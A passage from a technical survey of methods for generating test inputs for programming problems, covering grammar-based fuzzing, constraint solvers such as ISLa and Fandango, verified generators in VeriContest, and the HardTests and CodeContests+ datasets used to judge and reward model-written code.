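A grammar defines the possible inputs, and the probabilities of its rules determine how common each one is. Pavese, Soremekun and colleagues (2018), in *Inputs from Hell*, learn these probabilities from sample inputs and reverse them to generate unusual inputs.

First they parse the samples and count how often each rule applies. The expression `1*(2+3)` contains the digits 1, 2 and 3 once each, so each gets a probability of 1/3 and the other seven get zero. A generator with these probabilities makes similar inputs, such as `3*1*3`. To reverse the probabilities, they give each rule a weight of 1 divided by its count, then scale the weights to add up to 1. If one rule applied eight times and another twice, the weights are 1/8 and 1/2, so the probabilities change from 80% and 20% to 20% and 80%. A rule that never applied gets an infinite weight, so in the first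 example the seven unseen digits get a probability of 1/7 each, and 1, 2 and 3 get zero.

Reversal can also make the generator run forever. The sample has no subtraction, so the reversed grammar always replaces an expression with another expression minus something. To prevent this, after a set number of steps the generator ignores the probabilities and finishes the input in the shortest possible way.

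With a JavaScript grammar, this method found two short inputs that crashed Rhino, a JavaScript engine. One is `const [c, y, y] = [];`. Pavese and colleagues describe both inputs as valid, but this one declares `y` twice, which JavaScript forbids. The grammar allows this because it doesn't relate one name to another. An engine shouldn't crash on invalid code either, so the input still exposed a real bug.

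A related weakness of ordinary probabilistic grammars is that the probability of a rule doesn't depend on choices made elsewhere in the input. *ExplainFuzz* (2026) replaces the fixed probabilities with a model that can learn such dependencies. In five of seven formats, including SQL and JSON, this model predicted unseen inputs better than the two models it was compared with. More realistic inputs are more likely to be valid, but the model doesn't guarantee validity.

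Unusual inputs are more useful if test results guide the choice. Kirschner and Soremekun (2025), in *Directed Grammar-Based Test Generation*, run each batch of inputs, keep the one that comes closest to a goal such as causing an error or a long running time, and learn new probabilities from it. Their tool did better than all five alternatives in 86% of settings. Their example is a greatest common divisor function that divides by zero if its second argument is 0. The sample inputs contain mostly numbers of several digits, so the probabilities learned from them rarely produce a lone 0. Reversing those probabilities produces it often and exposes the error with `euclid(1,0)`. But the paper says the function is for two positive integers, so `euclid(1,0)` is an invalid input.

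## Enforcing constraints: ISLa, Fandango and VeriContest

The simplest way to keep an input like `euclid(1,0)` out of a test suite is to check every generated input and discard the invalid ones, which statisticians call *rejection sampling*. If a generator draws two numbers from 0 to 9, both are positive 81% of the time, so it discards few inputs. It discards far more when valid inputs are rare. Suppose a task takes a permutation, a list that contains each number from 1 to *n* exactly once. A random list of ten numbers from 1 to 10 is a permutation with probability 10!/10¹⁰, or about 1 in 2,756. For 20 numbers the probability is about 1 in 43 million, and for 100 it is about 1 in 10⁴².

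### Building valid inputs directly

A generator can avoid this waste by shuffling the numbers 1 to 10. It swaps the number in position 1 with the number in a random position from 1 to 10, then the number in position 2 with the number in a random position from 2 to 10, and so on. There are 10 × 9 × … × 2 = 10! possible sequences of choices, and each produces a different order, so all permutations are equally likely.

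Small changes to the code can skew the result. If each swap can use any position, there are 3³ = 27 equally likely series of swaps for three numbers. Since 27 isn't divisible by 6, three of the six possible orders come up five times in 27 and the other three come up four times. Every output is still a valid permutation, so a validator wouldn't detect the skew. Rejection sampling doesn't add this skew, because if all lists are equally likely at the start, all permutations are equally likely among the lists it keeps.

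The skew is much larger for trees. When a generator attaches each new node to a random earlier one, a tree of 100,000 nodes has an average depth of about 11. If it picks uniformly among all trees with numbered nodes, the average depth is about 400. The naive path-summing program still finishes quickly on such a tree, after about 40 million steps. A generator that attaches each node to one of the three nodes just before it produces an average depth of about 25,000, but its author has to know that deep trees matter.

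Grammars cause skew too. In *High-Performance Generation of Constrained Inputs*, Crump, Turcotte and colleagues (2025) describe a grammar in which a digit is either 0 or a non-zero digit. A generator that chooses evenly between the two produces 0 half the time and each other digit only 1 time in 18. They fix this by listing all ten digits and picking one at random.

### One condition on a table

Constructing valid inputs directly gets harder as conditions accumulate, which is a reason to state the conditions separately and let software satisfy them. ISLa and Fandango do this by attaching constraints to a grammar. Researchers have tried both on CSV files, which store a table as text, with one line per row and a separator between fields. Every row must have the same number of fields, which a plain grammar can't ensure.

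Rejection sampling is less adequate here than its acceptance rate suggests. Suppose the generator flips a coin after each field to decide whether to add another, and does the same after each row. Then about 61% of its files are valid, but half of all files have a single row and so are always valid. Two rows have the same number of fields one time in three, and ten rows do one time in 1,023. When rows do match, they usually have one field each, because that is the most common length. About 96% of the valid files therefore have only one row or only one column, and a program that mixes up rows and columns could pass on many of them.

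### ISLa: solving the constraint

Steinhöfel and Zeller (2022), in *Input Invariants*, introduce ISLa, a language for such constraints and a solver that generates inputs satisfying them. The constraints refer to the *parse tree*, which records the grammar rule behind each part of an input. They can therefore mention "every row" without saying where the rows are in the text. The CSV condition can be written like this, in slightly simplified notation:

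```
exists int c:
    forall <row> r:
        count(r, "<field>", c)
```

There must be some number *c* such that every row contains *c* fields. The solver keeps a queue of unfinished trees, each with the constraints that it still has to meet. Simplified, one file might develop as follows:

1. The solver treats *c* as an unknown and settles on a value, say 3.
2. It expands the tree with the grammar's rules until the tree contains rows, say two of them.
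3. It applies the constraint to each row, which gives two smaller constraints: this row has three fields, and so does that one.
4. The `count` condition has its own solving procedure, which expands each row to three fields.
5. No constraints remain, so an ordinary grammar generator fills in the fields at random.

ISLa uses the SMT solver Z3 to handle conditions on values. If a name must have three characters, ISLa requests a string of length 3 from Z3. Z3 might return three spaces, so ISLa also sends it a pattern that describes the names the grammar allows. Some conditions, such as checksums, are awkward to express in Z3's language, so users can add their own conditions and program the solving procedure in Python (Steinhöfel, 2022, electronic appendix).

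Steinhöfel and Zeller ran the solver twice on each of five formats, for one hour each time. They counted a file as valid if a program that reads the format accepted it. The table compares the plain grammar with the grammar plus all constraints. Scriptsize-C is a small subset of C, reStructuredText is a markup language, and TAR files bundle other files into an archive.

| Format | Lines of constraints | Share valid | Valid files per minute | Mean length of valid files, in characters |
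|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scriptsize-C | 10 | 24% → 100% | 113 → 387 | 2 → 26 |
| XML | 18 | 17% → 100% | 140 → 126 | 10 → 44 |
| TAR | 61 | 0% → 100% | 0 → 19 | none → 4,121 |
| reStructuredText | 24 | 34% → 100% | 88 → 404 | 13 → 31 |
| CSV | 4 | 61% → 100% | 490 → 127 | 9 → 1,103 |

The plain grammar's 61% for CSV agrees with the coin-flipping estimate, though partly by luck, since the real generator needn't flip fair coins.

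For XML and CSV, the constraints reduced the number of valid files per minute. They were still worthwhile because most of the valid files from the plain grammar, which rejection sampling would have kept, were trivial. The grammar's valid XML documents consisted almost entirely of self-closing tags such as `<a/>`. Only 0.03% of the documents with a separate opening tag, which needs a matching closing tag, were valid. The most common valid C program was a lone semicolon.

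An incomplete set of constraints can also lower the share of valid inputs. A rule that XML tags must match raised the share from 17% to 21%. Adding a rule that documents must declare the prefixes they use lowered it to 14%, because the solver added more attributes to satisfy the rule and many were duplicates, which XML forbids. A third rule, against duplicate attributes, raised the share to 100%.

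*Fuzzing MLIR Compilers with Custom Mutation Synthesis* (2024) reports more trouble using ISLa on MLIR, a framework for building compilers. The constraints, much like those for Scriptsize-C, were that a program must define a name before using it and must not define it twice. The solver often stalled indefinitely when asked for more than ten inputs, and a graduate student spent several days debugging the constraints. The paper promotes a competing tool, which is a reason to emphasize such problems, but MLIR is also far more complicated than any of the five formats in the table.

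### Fandango: searching for a solution

Amaya Zamudio, Smytzek and Zeller (2025), in *FANDANGO*, replaced the solver with an evolutionary search. Users write constraints in Python, with access to all its libraries. The CSV condition might look like this, again simplified:

```python
all(len(a.fields) == len(b.fields)
    for a in rows for b in rows)
```

The search starts with a population of random files from the grammar and scores each one by how close it comes to meeting the constraints. The constraint compares every row with every row, including itself, so a file whose rows have 2, 2 and 3 fields gets nine comparisons, of which five succeed. If the score is the share that succeed, this file gets 5/9. Fandango keeps the best files and makes new ones from the population, either by regenerating part of a file (mutation) or by exchanging parts between files (crossover). If a mutation regenerates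 the third row with two fields, the score rises to 9/9. Fandango repeats this process until every file in the population meets all the constraints or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds.

Amaya Zamudio and colleagues report that Fandango is one to three orders of magnitude faster than ISLa without a loss of precision. *Constraint-Driven Fuzzing at Scale with FANDANGO* (2026), which covers the tool's public release, describes the validity of its generated inputs as "near-perfect". The few invalid files matter little if a trainer runs the same Python constraint on every finished file and discards those that fail.

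On the CSV constraint, however, Crump and colleagues found that Fandango produced only files with one row or one column. They attribute this to the search's bias towards the simplest solutions. The coin-flipping estimate suggests that little searching is needed. More than half of the random starting files are already valid, and almost all of those are trivial. A one-row file starts with a perfect score.

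When Crump and colleagues also required exactly three rows and three columns, Fandango took more than ten seconds per valid file. ISLa produced a CSV file about every half second, and its files averaged over a thousand characters. The measurements come from different computers and perhaps different wordings of the constraint, but Fandango's general speed advantage doesn't hold here.

Rejection sampling might beat both tools on the three-by-three table. When a generator makes its choices by coin flip, one file in 4,096 has that size. The fastest grammar-based generators make millions of files per second, so they could produce hundreds of valid ones per second if checking keeps up. For a ten-by-ten table the chance is about 1 in 10³³, so only construction, solving or search is practical.

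Crump and colleagues wrote Fandango-RS, a version of Fandango that translates the grammar into Rust and runs three to four orders of magnitude faster. Fandango adds up the scores for all constraints, which favours files that meet the easy ones, whereas Fandango-RS compares the scores on each constraint separately. Suppose file A scores 1.0 on an easy constraint and 0.2 on a hard one, while file B scores 0.5 and 0.6. A has the higher total, 1.2 to 1.1, although B is much closer to meeting the hard constraint. Fandango-RS can keep both files because each scores higher than the other on one constraint. For a subset of C, this method produced 877 valid programs per minute. Neither the original Fandango nor Fandango-RS with summed scores produced any.

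Generating inputs quickly doesn't ensure that they vary. Fandango's project page lists "high diversity inputs" among the features planned for 2026. These papers measure validity, generation speed and grammar coverage, but not how many wrong solutions to a programming task the inputs would catch.

### VeriContest: proving the generator correct

A generator program can also come with a mathematical proof that its outputs are always valid. In *VeriContest*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write such generators for 1,006 problems from Codeforces and LeetCode, a website for practising programming problems. The generators are written in Rust, and a program called Verus checks the proofs. In Verus, a function's precondition goes under `requires` and the properties of its result go under `ensures`. Verus accepts the function only if the proof covers every possible call, which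 test runs cannot establish.

The task in LeetCode problem 34 is to find the first and last positions of a target number in a sorted list. The precondition requires a list of at most 100,000 numbers in non-decreasing order, with the target and every number in the list between −10⁹ and 10⁹. The generator's `ensures` clause must imply this precondition.

One possible generator starts with a number in the allowed range and repeatedly adds a random gap of zero or more, but never goes above 10⁹. The proof needs a *loop invariant*, a statement that stays true throughout the loop. Here it could be "the list so far is in order, and all its numbers are within the range". Verus checks that the statement holds before the loop starts, that each pass through the loop preserves it, and that it implies the precondition at the end. If the model forgets the upper limit, the second check fails because a large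 enough gap would take the next number above 10⁹, a mistake that a thousand runs with small gaps might never reveal.

Many of the generators have several modes, such as inserting, removing or swapping elements while keeping a list sorted. Xie and colleagues also asked the model to identify likely mistakes and write further modes to expose them, using inputs such as lists of minimal or maximal size and lists with many duplicates. Some preconditions require that something exists, for example that two numbers in the list add up to the target. The generator then has to ensure that such a pair exists, perhaps by choosing two numbers from the list and setting the target to their sum.

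The result is an average of 246.4 tests per problem, which Xie and colleagues call positive tests because each pairs an input with its correct output. Together, the tests run 99.60% of the lines in the reference solutions.

For a fixed test suite, running a correct validator on every input gives the same guarantee of validity as a proof. A proof is more useful when the generator has to make new inputs during training, or when the precondition is slow to check, as it can be if it requires something to exist somewhere in a large input.

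### What the proof leaves open

The proof doesn't require the inputs to vary, so a generator that returned the same one-element list every time would still pass verification. The modes are meant to prevent this, but they depend on how well the model picks the inputs that matter, and Verus doesn't check that.

As with HumanEval, high coverage is weak evidence that the tests expose bugs, and line coverage is an even looser measure than branch coverage.

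VeriContest's procedure comes close to a better measure. Xie and colleagues had a model write five subtly faulty versions of each solution to obtain wrong outputs for another purpose. They kept a version only if it passed some tests and failed others, so they discarded any that passed every test. Such a version would point to a gap in the suite, unless the model's change had no effect on the output. Counting these versions would help show how strong the tests are.

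The benchmark scores don't settle the question either. GPT-5.5 passed the tests on 97.5% of the problems, including all 54 Codeforces problems rated 1,400 to 1,900, the hardest in the benchmark. The model may be that good, it may have seen the problems in training, or the tests for hard problems may be too weak. Submitting its programs to Codeforces would help distinguish these explanations.

### What a precondition costs

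Proving that a generator's outputs satisfy a precondition guarantees valid inputs only if the precondition is correct. When Xie and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.7 to write a complete solution to problem 34, including its precondition, it left out the requirement that the list be sorted. A generator proved against that precondition could output 3, 1, 2, an input on which correct programs may disagree. A precondition that is too strict would exclude some kinds of valid input from the suite.

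At least two experts therefore reviewed each problem. They agreed on 993 of the 1,006 preconditions. All 13 disputed preconditions needed correction, as did one they had agreed on. Reviewing the whole specification, the code and the proof took about seven minutes per problem. At that rate, the 13,328 training problems in CodeContests would take about 1,550 hours. Leaving the work to a model would take less expert time but be riskier. When GPT-5.5 wrote specifications from the problem statements alone, a wrong precondition was the only fault in about 83 of the 1,006, and many more had syntax errors.

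Xie and colleagues screened 3,654 problems and ended up with only 1,006, mostly because the benchmark also required them to write solutions and prove them correct. They excluded 897 problems for needing complex data structures, for example, and 159 more failed because nobody could prove in time that a strategy was optimal. A code reward doesn't need those proofs, so a trainer could prove only the generator and take the expected outputs from a solution that the contest site has accepted. This would probably make many of the excluded problems usable.

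## HardTests: four kinds of generator program written by a language model

A proof can guarantee that a generator makes only valid inputs, but it takes expert time and doesn't show whether the inputs expose any bugs. In most recent work on contest problems, a language model instead writes an ordinary generator program and other software checks the inputs afterwards, which gives less certainty. *HARDTESTS* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) did this for 26,600 problems and had the model write different generators to target different kinds of mistake.

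### Why the model should write a program

A language model can also write test inputs directly, as ChatGPT did for EvalPlus's seeds. The main obstacle is length. This function makes inputs for the path-summing task, in which a program adds up the distances from every node of a tree to its root:

```python
import random

def make_tree(n, chain):
    lines = [str(n)]
    for i in range(2, n + 1):
        parent = i - 1 if chain else random.randint(1, i - 1)
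        lines.append(f"{parent} {i}")
    return "\n".join(lines)
```

With `chain` on, each node's parent is the node before it. For 100,000 nodes, the result is almost 1.2 million characters long, far more than anyone would want a model to write out.

The naive program, which walks every path separately, takes about 1.1 million steps on a random tree of this size and about five billion (0 + 1 + … + 99,999) on the chain. A better program stores each node's depth as its parent's depth plus one, and takes 100,000 steps on either tree. Only the chain distinguishes the two programs, and the code that generates it differs from the code for the random tree by one expression.

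Programs are also more consistent than a model writing inputs directly. The function prints *n* and then runs its loop *n* − 1 times, so the number of edges is always right. A model that writes an input number by number has to keep count. In the LogiCase experiments, ChatGPT produced invalid tests for nearly four times as many problems when it wrote the tests directly as when it wrote grammars.

The third advantage is repeatability. A program's random numbers depend on a starting value called the random seed (unrelated to a seed input), so the same program with the same random seed can make the same tests again. Wang and colleagues built their generators so that the same command gives identical tests on every platform, so a trainer can store commands instead of large files. *X-Coder* (2026) also has the model set a random seed. The generators printed in He and colleagues' paper don't set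 one, so reusing exactly those tests requires keeping the files.

### Kimi k1.5's generators

*Kimi k1.5* (Kimi Team, 2025), published in January 2025, is an early report of a laboratory using such generators in its own training. The team had its base model write them with CYaRon, a Python library that makes random trees, graphs, strings and other contest data, and gave the model the problem statement and the library's usage instructions. Each generator made 50 inputs, and the team ran ten correct submissions on each input. It kept an input if at least seven of the ten gave matching outputs, and kept the problem if at least nine of the ten then passed all the remaining tests.

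In a sample of 1,000 contest problems, about 614 needed no special checker. For 463 of these, or about three in four, the generator made at least 40 inputs that passed the seven-of-ten rule. In the end, 323 of the original 1,000 problems reached training.

The nine-of-ten rule is a rough test of the suite's TPR. A suite that accepts only half of all correct programs passes about 1% of the time, and one that accepts 95% of them passes about 91% of the time. The rule would have removed nearly all of the 4,000 CodeContests problems whose tests reject most correct programs. But there is no similar rule for wrong programs, so a suite that accepted every program would pass.

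### Four kinds of input

HardTests handled wrong programs more carefully. GPT-4o wrote all the inputs and generators, for an average of 23 cents per problem. Its prompt included the problem statement, a correct human solution, and a validator it had written earlier.

One of the paper's examples is Codeforces problem 1141A. The input is two integers with 1 ≤ *n* ≤ *m* ≤ 500 million. The program must print how many multiplications by 2 or 3 turn *n* into *m*, or −1 if that is impossible.

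| Kind of input | How it is made | In problem 1141A |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The model writes ten inputs of at most 300 characters | `120 51840`, `42 42`, `48 72` and seven more |
| Random | One function draws values within the stated ranges; 20 calls | Not used |
| By answer category | One function per category; ten calls each | "Possible": multiply *n* by 2 or 3 several times. "Impossible": choose an *m* that isn't a multiple of *n* |
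| Hacking | One function per imagined failure; ten calls each | *n* from 1 to 5 with *m* from 400 to 500 million; *m* equal to *n* |

When a problem's answers fall into distinct groups, the category generators replace the random generator, so no problem has both. In problem 1141A, the answer for two random integers is almost always −1, so a program that always printed −1 would pass a suite of random inputs.

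Following the prompt for hacking inputs, the model first describes flawed solutions, such as a brute-force search or a program that forgets a special case. It then writes a function for each situation in which they would fail. AtCoder problem ABC139C shows why random inputs aren't enough. The task is to find the longest walk to the right that never goes up in a row of up to 100,000 heights. A slow program tries every starting point. On random heights, each walk ends after fewer than two comparisons on average, so the program makes about 170,000 in total. On heights that always decrease, it makes about five billion, like the path-summing program on a chain. GPT-4o's generator for decreasing heights was the one that exposed the slow program.

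A hacking input can also expose a bug it wasn't designed for. In 1141A, the small *n* and large *m* target a recursive search that tries every sequence of multiplications. The search makes about ten million calls, which a C++ program finishes quickly. But suppose another program checks that *m* is a multiple of *n* and counts the factors of 2 and 3 in *m*/*n*, without checking for other factors. For *n* = 1 and *m* = 500 million, it prints a count, although the factors of 5 make the task impossible. None of the ten direct inputs exposes this mistake. The "impossible" generator can't expose it either, because it never makes *m* a multiple of *n*. Ten inputs from the small-*n* generator will almost certainly expose it.

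The prompt forbids loops that redraw values until a condition holds, since they might never end. The model has to construct valid inputs instead. For a file of several cases whose lengths can total at most 200,000, the prompt shows how to choose the total first and then split it at random points. LogiCase's grammars couldn't express a limit on the combined length of the cases.

However, this method tends to produce many short cases. If the number of cases is random between 1 and 1,000, a typical file has about 500 cases with about 200 items each. A program that compares every pair of items in a case then needs only about 20 million comparisons, whereas a single case of 200,000 items would take 20 billion. A hacking generator could put all the items in one case, but the prompt also forbids hacking generators that merely make the data as large as possible, so a model might skip this input,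 which is the one that matters here.

### Checking the inputs and the outputs

The validator removes invalid inputs before any solution runs on them. According to the prompt, it must check every condition that the problem statement "guarantees", unless the check would take too long or make the code too complicated. In one of the prompt's examples, the input is a list computed from a hidden permutation. Each entry is the sum of the earlier numbers in the permutation that are smaller than the current one. The validator checks only the length of the list and the range of *n*. A generator that draws a permutation and computes the sums from it produces a valid list, but a list written directly can be invalid and still pass. For example, the list 0, 1, 2 would pass, although no permutation of 1, 2 and 3 produces it.

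*rStar-Coder* (2025), published in the same month as HardTests, also prompts for a validator, together with a CYaRon generator that takes the problem size as an argument. Both methods use a validator because a generator can produce invalid inputs, as happens with problem 1141A. GPT-4o's "possible" generator for that problem stops multiplying only after *m* exceeds 500 million, so it can output an *m* that is too large. With the settings in its code, it does so in nearly nine of ten inputs. The validator printed with it would accept all of these invalid inputs, because it checks the range of *n* but not that of *m*.

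The effect of these invalid inputs depends on how a program works. Most solutions divide *m* by *n* and still give the right answer, but a recursive C++ search multiplies numbers up to *m* by 3. The product stays below 1.5 billion on valid inputs, so it fits in a 32-bit integer. It can overflow on these invalid inputs, and a correct program may crash.

HardTests takes the expected outputs from up to eight human solutions. It looks for two whose outputs match on more than 90% of the inputs, and keeps the inputs on which those two agree. This gives far less protection against invalid inputs than AlphaCode's 30 solutions did. If half of all correct programs crash on a particular invalid input, two random solutions will both run without crashing a quarter of the time, while 30 almost never would. The rule is looser because many of the human solutions come from less reliable sources, and one faulty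 solution among eight shouldn't cause the whole problem to be discarded.

For about a quarter of the problems, GPT-4o also wrote a checker. The pipeline uses the checker when comparing the two human solutions, which lets it keep inputs with several right answers that AlphaCode's filter threw away.

The pipeline produced tests for 81.9% of the 32,500 problems. For 6.6% of the problems, all the supposedly correct solutions were faulty; for 5.9%, the agreement rule removed every output; and for 3.7%, no valid input remained. The pipeline discards what fails, whereas that of Wang and colleagues returns the validator's errors to the model for repair.

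### How well the tests judge programs

To evaluate the tests, He and colleagues took 1,253 problems from AtCoder and Codeforces and had three models write ten programs for each. They also sampled ten human submissions for each of 800 Codeforces problems. The true verdicts came from AtCoder's official tests and from Codeforces itself.

The table compares HardTests with the mutated CodeContests tests and with TACO, a dataset for which a language model wrote the added inputs directly. Each cell gives precision, then TPR, in percent. The difficulty levels come from Luogu, a Chinese contest site that grades problems from 1 (beginner) to 7 (national olympiad). The averages weight the four groups equally.

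| Programs by | Tests | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 and above | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | TACO | 96 / 80 | 76 / 81 | 54 / 65 | 18 / 90 | 61 / 79 |
| | CodeContests | 93 / 93 | 64 / 86 | 39 / 66 | 11 / 100 | 52 / 86 |
| | HardTests | 95 / 98 | 95 / 98 | 71 / 75 | 56 / 95 | 79 / 92 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | TACO | 93 / 81 | 87 / 77 | 67 / 74 | 34 / 85 | 70 / 79 |
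| | CodeContests | 90 / 95 | 77 / 80 | 56 / 85 | 24 / 99 | 62 / 90 |
| | HardTests | 93 / 99 | 91 / 98 | 82 / 90 | 60 / 94 | 82 / 95 |
| GPT-4o | TACO | 100 / 76 | 97 / 76 | 91 / 75 | 63 / 75 | 88 / 75 |
| | CodeContests | 99 / 94 | 95 / 86 | 87 / 84 | 58 / 92 | 85 / 89 |
| | HardTests | 99 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 93 | 82 / 96 | 93 / 96 |
| Humans | TACO | 96 / 89 | 91 / 82 | 76 / 79 | 62 / 74 | 81 / 81 |
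| | CodeContests | 94 / 90 | 87 / 90 | 73 / 85 | 57 / 80 | 78 / 86 |
| | HardTests | 93 / 94 | 85 / 95 | 74 / 94 | 64 / 89 | 79 / 93 |

HardTests has the highest average precision for all three models. For human programs, TACO's precision is slightly higher, but it rejects far more correct programs. HardTests' lead is largest for weak models. They write fewer correct programs, which lowers precision for any suite but doesn't explain the larger lead. The HardTests paper attributes the lead to its large inputs, which catch programs that exceed the time limit. These make up 30% of the models' wrong programs but only 15% of the human ones. This difference makes the results on model programs more relevant to a reward than those on human programs.

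Even so, nearly half of the weakest model's accepted programs on hard problems were wrong. Using these tests to train a 7B model on such problems would still give a large share of the rewards to wrong programs.

The Codeforces figures are less certain than the AtCoder ones. He et al. couldn't submit every program to Codeforces, so they submitted 5% of the programs on which the three suites agreed and half of those on which the suites disagreed. They don't explain how they weighted the two groups, and equal weights would exaggerate the differences between suites.

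### What each kind of generator added

He and colleagues repeated the evaluation with only the direct inputs, and then with the random or category inputs added. These are the average precisions, in percent:

| Programs by | Direct inputs only | With random or category inputs | With hacking inputs too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 42 | 65 | 79 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 53 | 73 | 82 |
| GPT-4o | 81 | 91 | 93 |
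| Humans | 63 | 77 | 79 |

The direct inputs alone have an average TPR of 92% to 98%, depending on who wrote the programs, so correct programs seldom fail on them after validation. But these inputs are too small to catch many wrong programs. The hacking inputs lower TPR by less than one point on average.

In their slides for a 2026 conference, He and colleagues call the hacking generators "the missing piece", but the detailed results are more mixed. On AtCoder problems of level 4 and above, the published percentages for the 7B model are consistent with a total of 15 correct programs. Of these, 14 passed the direct inputs, along with 129 wrong programs. Adding random or category inputs cut the number of wrong programs that passed from 129 to 11, and adding hacking inputs then cut it to 10, so the size of the inputs accounted for nearly all of the reduction.

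Most of the 7B model's gain from hacking inputs comes from level 2 on Codeforces, where precision rose from 41% to 93%. On AtCoder, precision at that level was already 98% and did not change. For GPT-4o's programs, hacking inputs made little difference at level 2 on Codeforces. Their value seems to depend heavily on whether a problem has a plausible wrong solution and whether the model under training is weak enough to produce it.

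HardTests also has few redundant tests. It averages 39 tests per problem, and when He and colleagues removed a random 60% of them on 500 AtCoder problems, precision fell by 5.9 points. The same cut to the official tests lowered precision by 0.6 points. Low redundancy saves computing time, but it also means that some wrong programs fail only one or two tests, and will pass if the agreement rule discards those.

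Better models write better generators. On 500 AtCoder problems, precision at level 4 was 93% when Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the generators, 87% with Kimi K2, 84% with GPT-4o, and 77% with Qwen3-Coder. The TPR was at least 97% for all four.

### Comparisons with older methods

He and colleagues also tried AFL++, a widely used fuzzer that mutates inputs without using the problem statement. The reported rates match a sample with 23 correct programs, of which seven passed the fuzzer's tests and 20 passed HardTests. They attribute the fuzzer's low rate to its many invalid inputs, a weakness AlphaCode's mutation also had.

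SymPrompt asks a language model for inputs that follow particular paths through a program. On 163 programs written by GPT-4o, its inputs timed out none of the 36 slow programs, while HardTests rejected all 36. But SymPrompt had a slightly higher true positive rate, 95% to 91%. In one case HardTests timed out a correct program on a tree with nearly 100,000 nodes because the time limit was too short for the machine. Large inputs only work as a test of speed if the time limit suits the machine.

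HardTests can also work without a human solution. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a brute-force solution to each problem, which is easier to get right than a fast one, and ten small but awkward inputs for the brute-force solution to solve. An eleventh input has the maximum size and tests only whether a program finishes in time. On 165 AtCoder problems, these tests accepted 18% of the wrong programs and rejected 2% of the correct ones. When the same model wrote complete test cases directly, as in an earlier method called AceCoder, the tests accepted 32% of the wrong programs and rejected 3% of the correct ones.

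### A lower TPR in another study

Cai and colleagues, whose own method revises generators after running them against real programs, measured a TNR of 89% but a TPR of only 68% for HardTests in 2026. They suggest that HardTests rejects valid solutions because it focuses too much on edge cases. But a correct program handles every valid input, however unusual, so the failures must come from invalid inputs, wrong expected outputs, faulty checkers, or time limits that the programs can't meet on the machine in use.

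Some of He and colleagues' own figures support this. At level 3 on Codeforces, HardTests' TPR for the 7B model's programs was just 56%. The other two suites had even lower TPRs, 39% and 48%, so those problems probably had some difficulty that affected all three. In a comparison with TrickCatcher, another test generator, HardTests' TPR was 78% on 209 model-written programs. Anyone who trains on HardTests should first run known correct solutions on its tests, as Kimi Team did, and drop the problems where several fail.

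### Training with the tests

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with four billion parameters, in two ways. They evaluated it on 105 problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems, after removing LiveCodeBench problems from their dataset. Besides pass@1, they report pass@10, the share of problems the model solves at least once in ten attempts.

*Rejection sampling* is used here to choose training examples instead of inputs. A model writes several solutions and then trains on a selection of them. HardTests had Qwen3-4B write five solutions per problem and used the tests to label each one right or wrong. From 4,989 problems with at least one of each, it built three training sets with one solution per problem. The first set used right solutions, the second wrong ones, and the third solutions picked at random.

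For reinforcement learning, HardTests used GRPO with an all-or-nothing reward on about 5,000 problems that its dataset shares with TACO. One run used the HardTests test suites and the other used TACO's.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.5 | 56.2 |
| Rejection sampling, wrong solutions | 34.0 | 54.9 |
| Rejection sampling, random solutions | 32.8 | 57.1 |
| Rejection sampling, right solutions | 36.0 | 60.0 |
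| Reinforcement learning, TACO's tests | 37.0 | 57.1 |
| Reinforcement learning, HardTests | 39.4 | 64.8 |

All three kinds of rejection sampling lowered pass@1. Training on correct solutions lowered it least and raised pass@10. But random solutions did worse on pass@1 than incorrect ones, which suggests that differences of a point or so are noise. The experiment shows some benefit from choosing solutions that pass, but it doesn't compare test suites, because HardTests sorted the solutions for all three sets. Showing that better tests select better solutions would require a set sorted by TACO's tests.

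The reinforcement-learning runs come closer to isolating test quality, because they used the same model, problems, algorithm and settings and differed only in the tests. After training with HardTests, the model solved 68 of the 105 problems within ten attempts, compared with 60 after training with TACO's tests and 59 before training. Training with HardTests raised pass@1 by only about one point.

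He and colleagues report one run per suite, so the eight extra problems could partly be luck. TACO's drop of 1.5 points in pass@1 is also too small to show that its tests made the model worse. According to the mathematical analysis by Rad and colleagues, such tests should slow learning, since they still favour correct programs. Training was also short, because He and colleagues took the best checkpoint within 100 steps. At 32 per step, the model would have seen at most 3,200 of the 5,000 problems.

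The HardTests paper also cites the validation rewards during training as evidence, because the curve for HardTests is generally higher. However, if each run scored its validation programs with its own tests, the curves would differ even for identical models, because TACO's tests reject about a fifth to a quarter of the correct programs in the evaluation, which lowers the reward.

HardTests also differs from TACO in having checkers. Without them, TACO fails a correct program for printing a decimal number with more digits than the reference. The runs are evidence that a better suite helps training, but they can't show how much of the gain came from the hacking inputs, the larger random inputs or the checkers.

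## CodeContests+: pairing each generator with a validator

HardTests discards any input that fails the validator. Wang and colleagues at Peking University and ByteDance Seed instead send the validator's error message back to the language model, which repairs the generator. Their dataset, CodeContests+, covers 11,690 of the 13,610 problems in CodeContests. They dropped the others for reasons such as a missing statement or one that can't be understood without its picture.

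### One generator and about twenty commands

A language model reads the problem statement, lists the constraints on the input, and predicts what mistakes contestants might make. It then writes one C++ generator whose settings control the size and kind of input, and about 20 commands that run it with different settings.

Wang and colleagues print the generator for Codeforces problem 152E. The input describes a garden of *n* × *m* squares, with the number of flowers on each square and the positions of up to seven important squares. The task is to cover some squares with concrete so that the important ones are connected, while destroying as few flowers as possible. One of the commands is:

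`./gen -n 10 -m 20 -k 7 -type corners`

This makes a garden of 10 rows and 20 columns with seven important squares, four in the corners and three in random places. Other types put either one flower or a thousand on every square.

The generator uses testlib, a C++ library from Codeforces that problem setters use to write generators, validators and checkers. Testlib reads settings like `-n 10` and produces the same random numbers on every platform, whereas C++'s own random functions can vary between compilers. Wang and colleagues adapted testlib to make it easier for language models to use and forbade the model to use other random functions.

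testlib calculates the random seed from the text of the command, so the same command always makes the same garden. To get another garden of the same kind, a trainer can add any label to the end of the command, such as `2`. The generator ignores the label, but the different text gives a different seed.

The dataset comes in five sizes, made by running every command one to five times with different seeds. These versions average 25, 44, 62, 80 and 98 tests per problem. Each run after the first adds only about 18 tests, probably because some commands produce the same input whatever the seed, and the team kept only one copy of each input.

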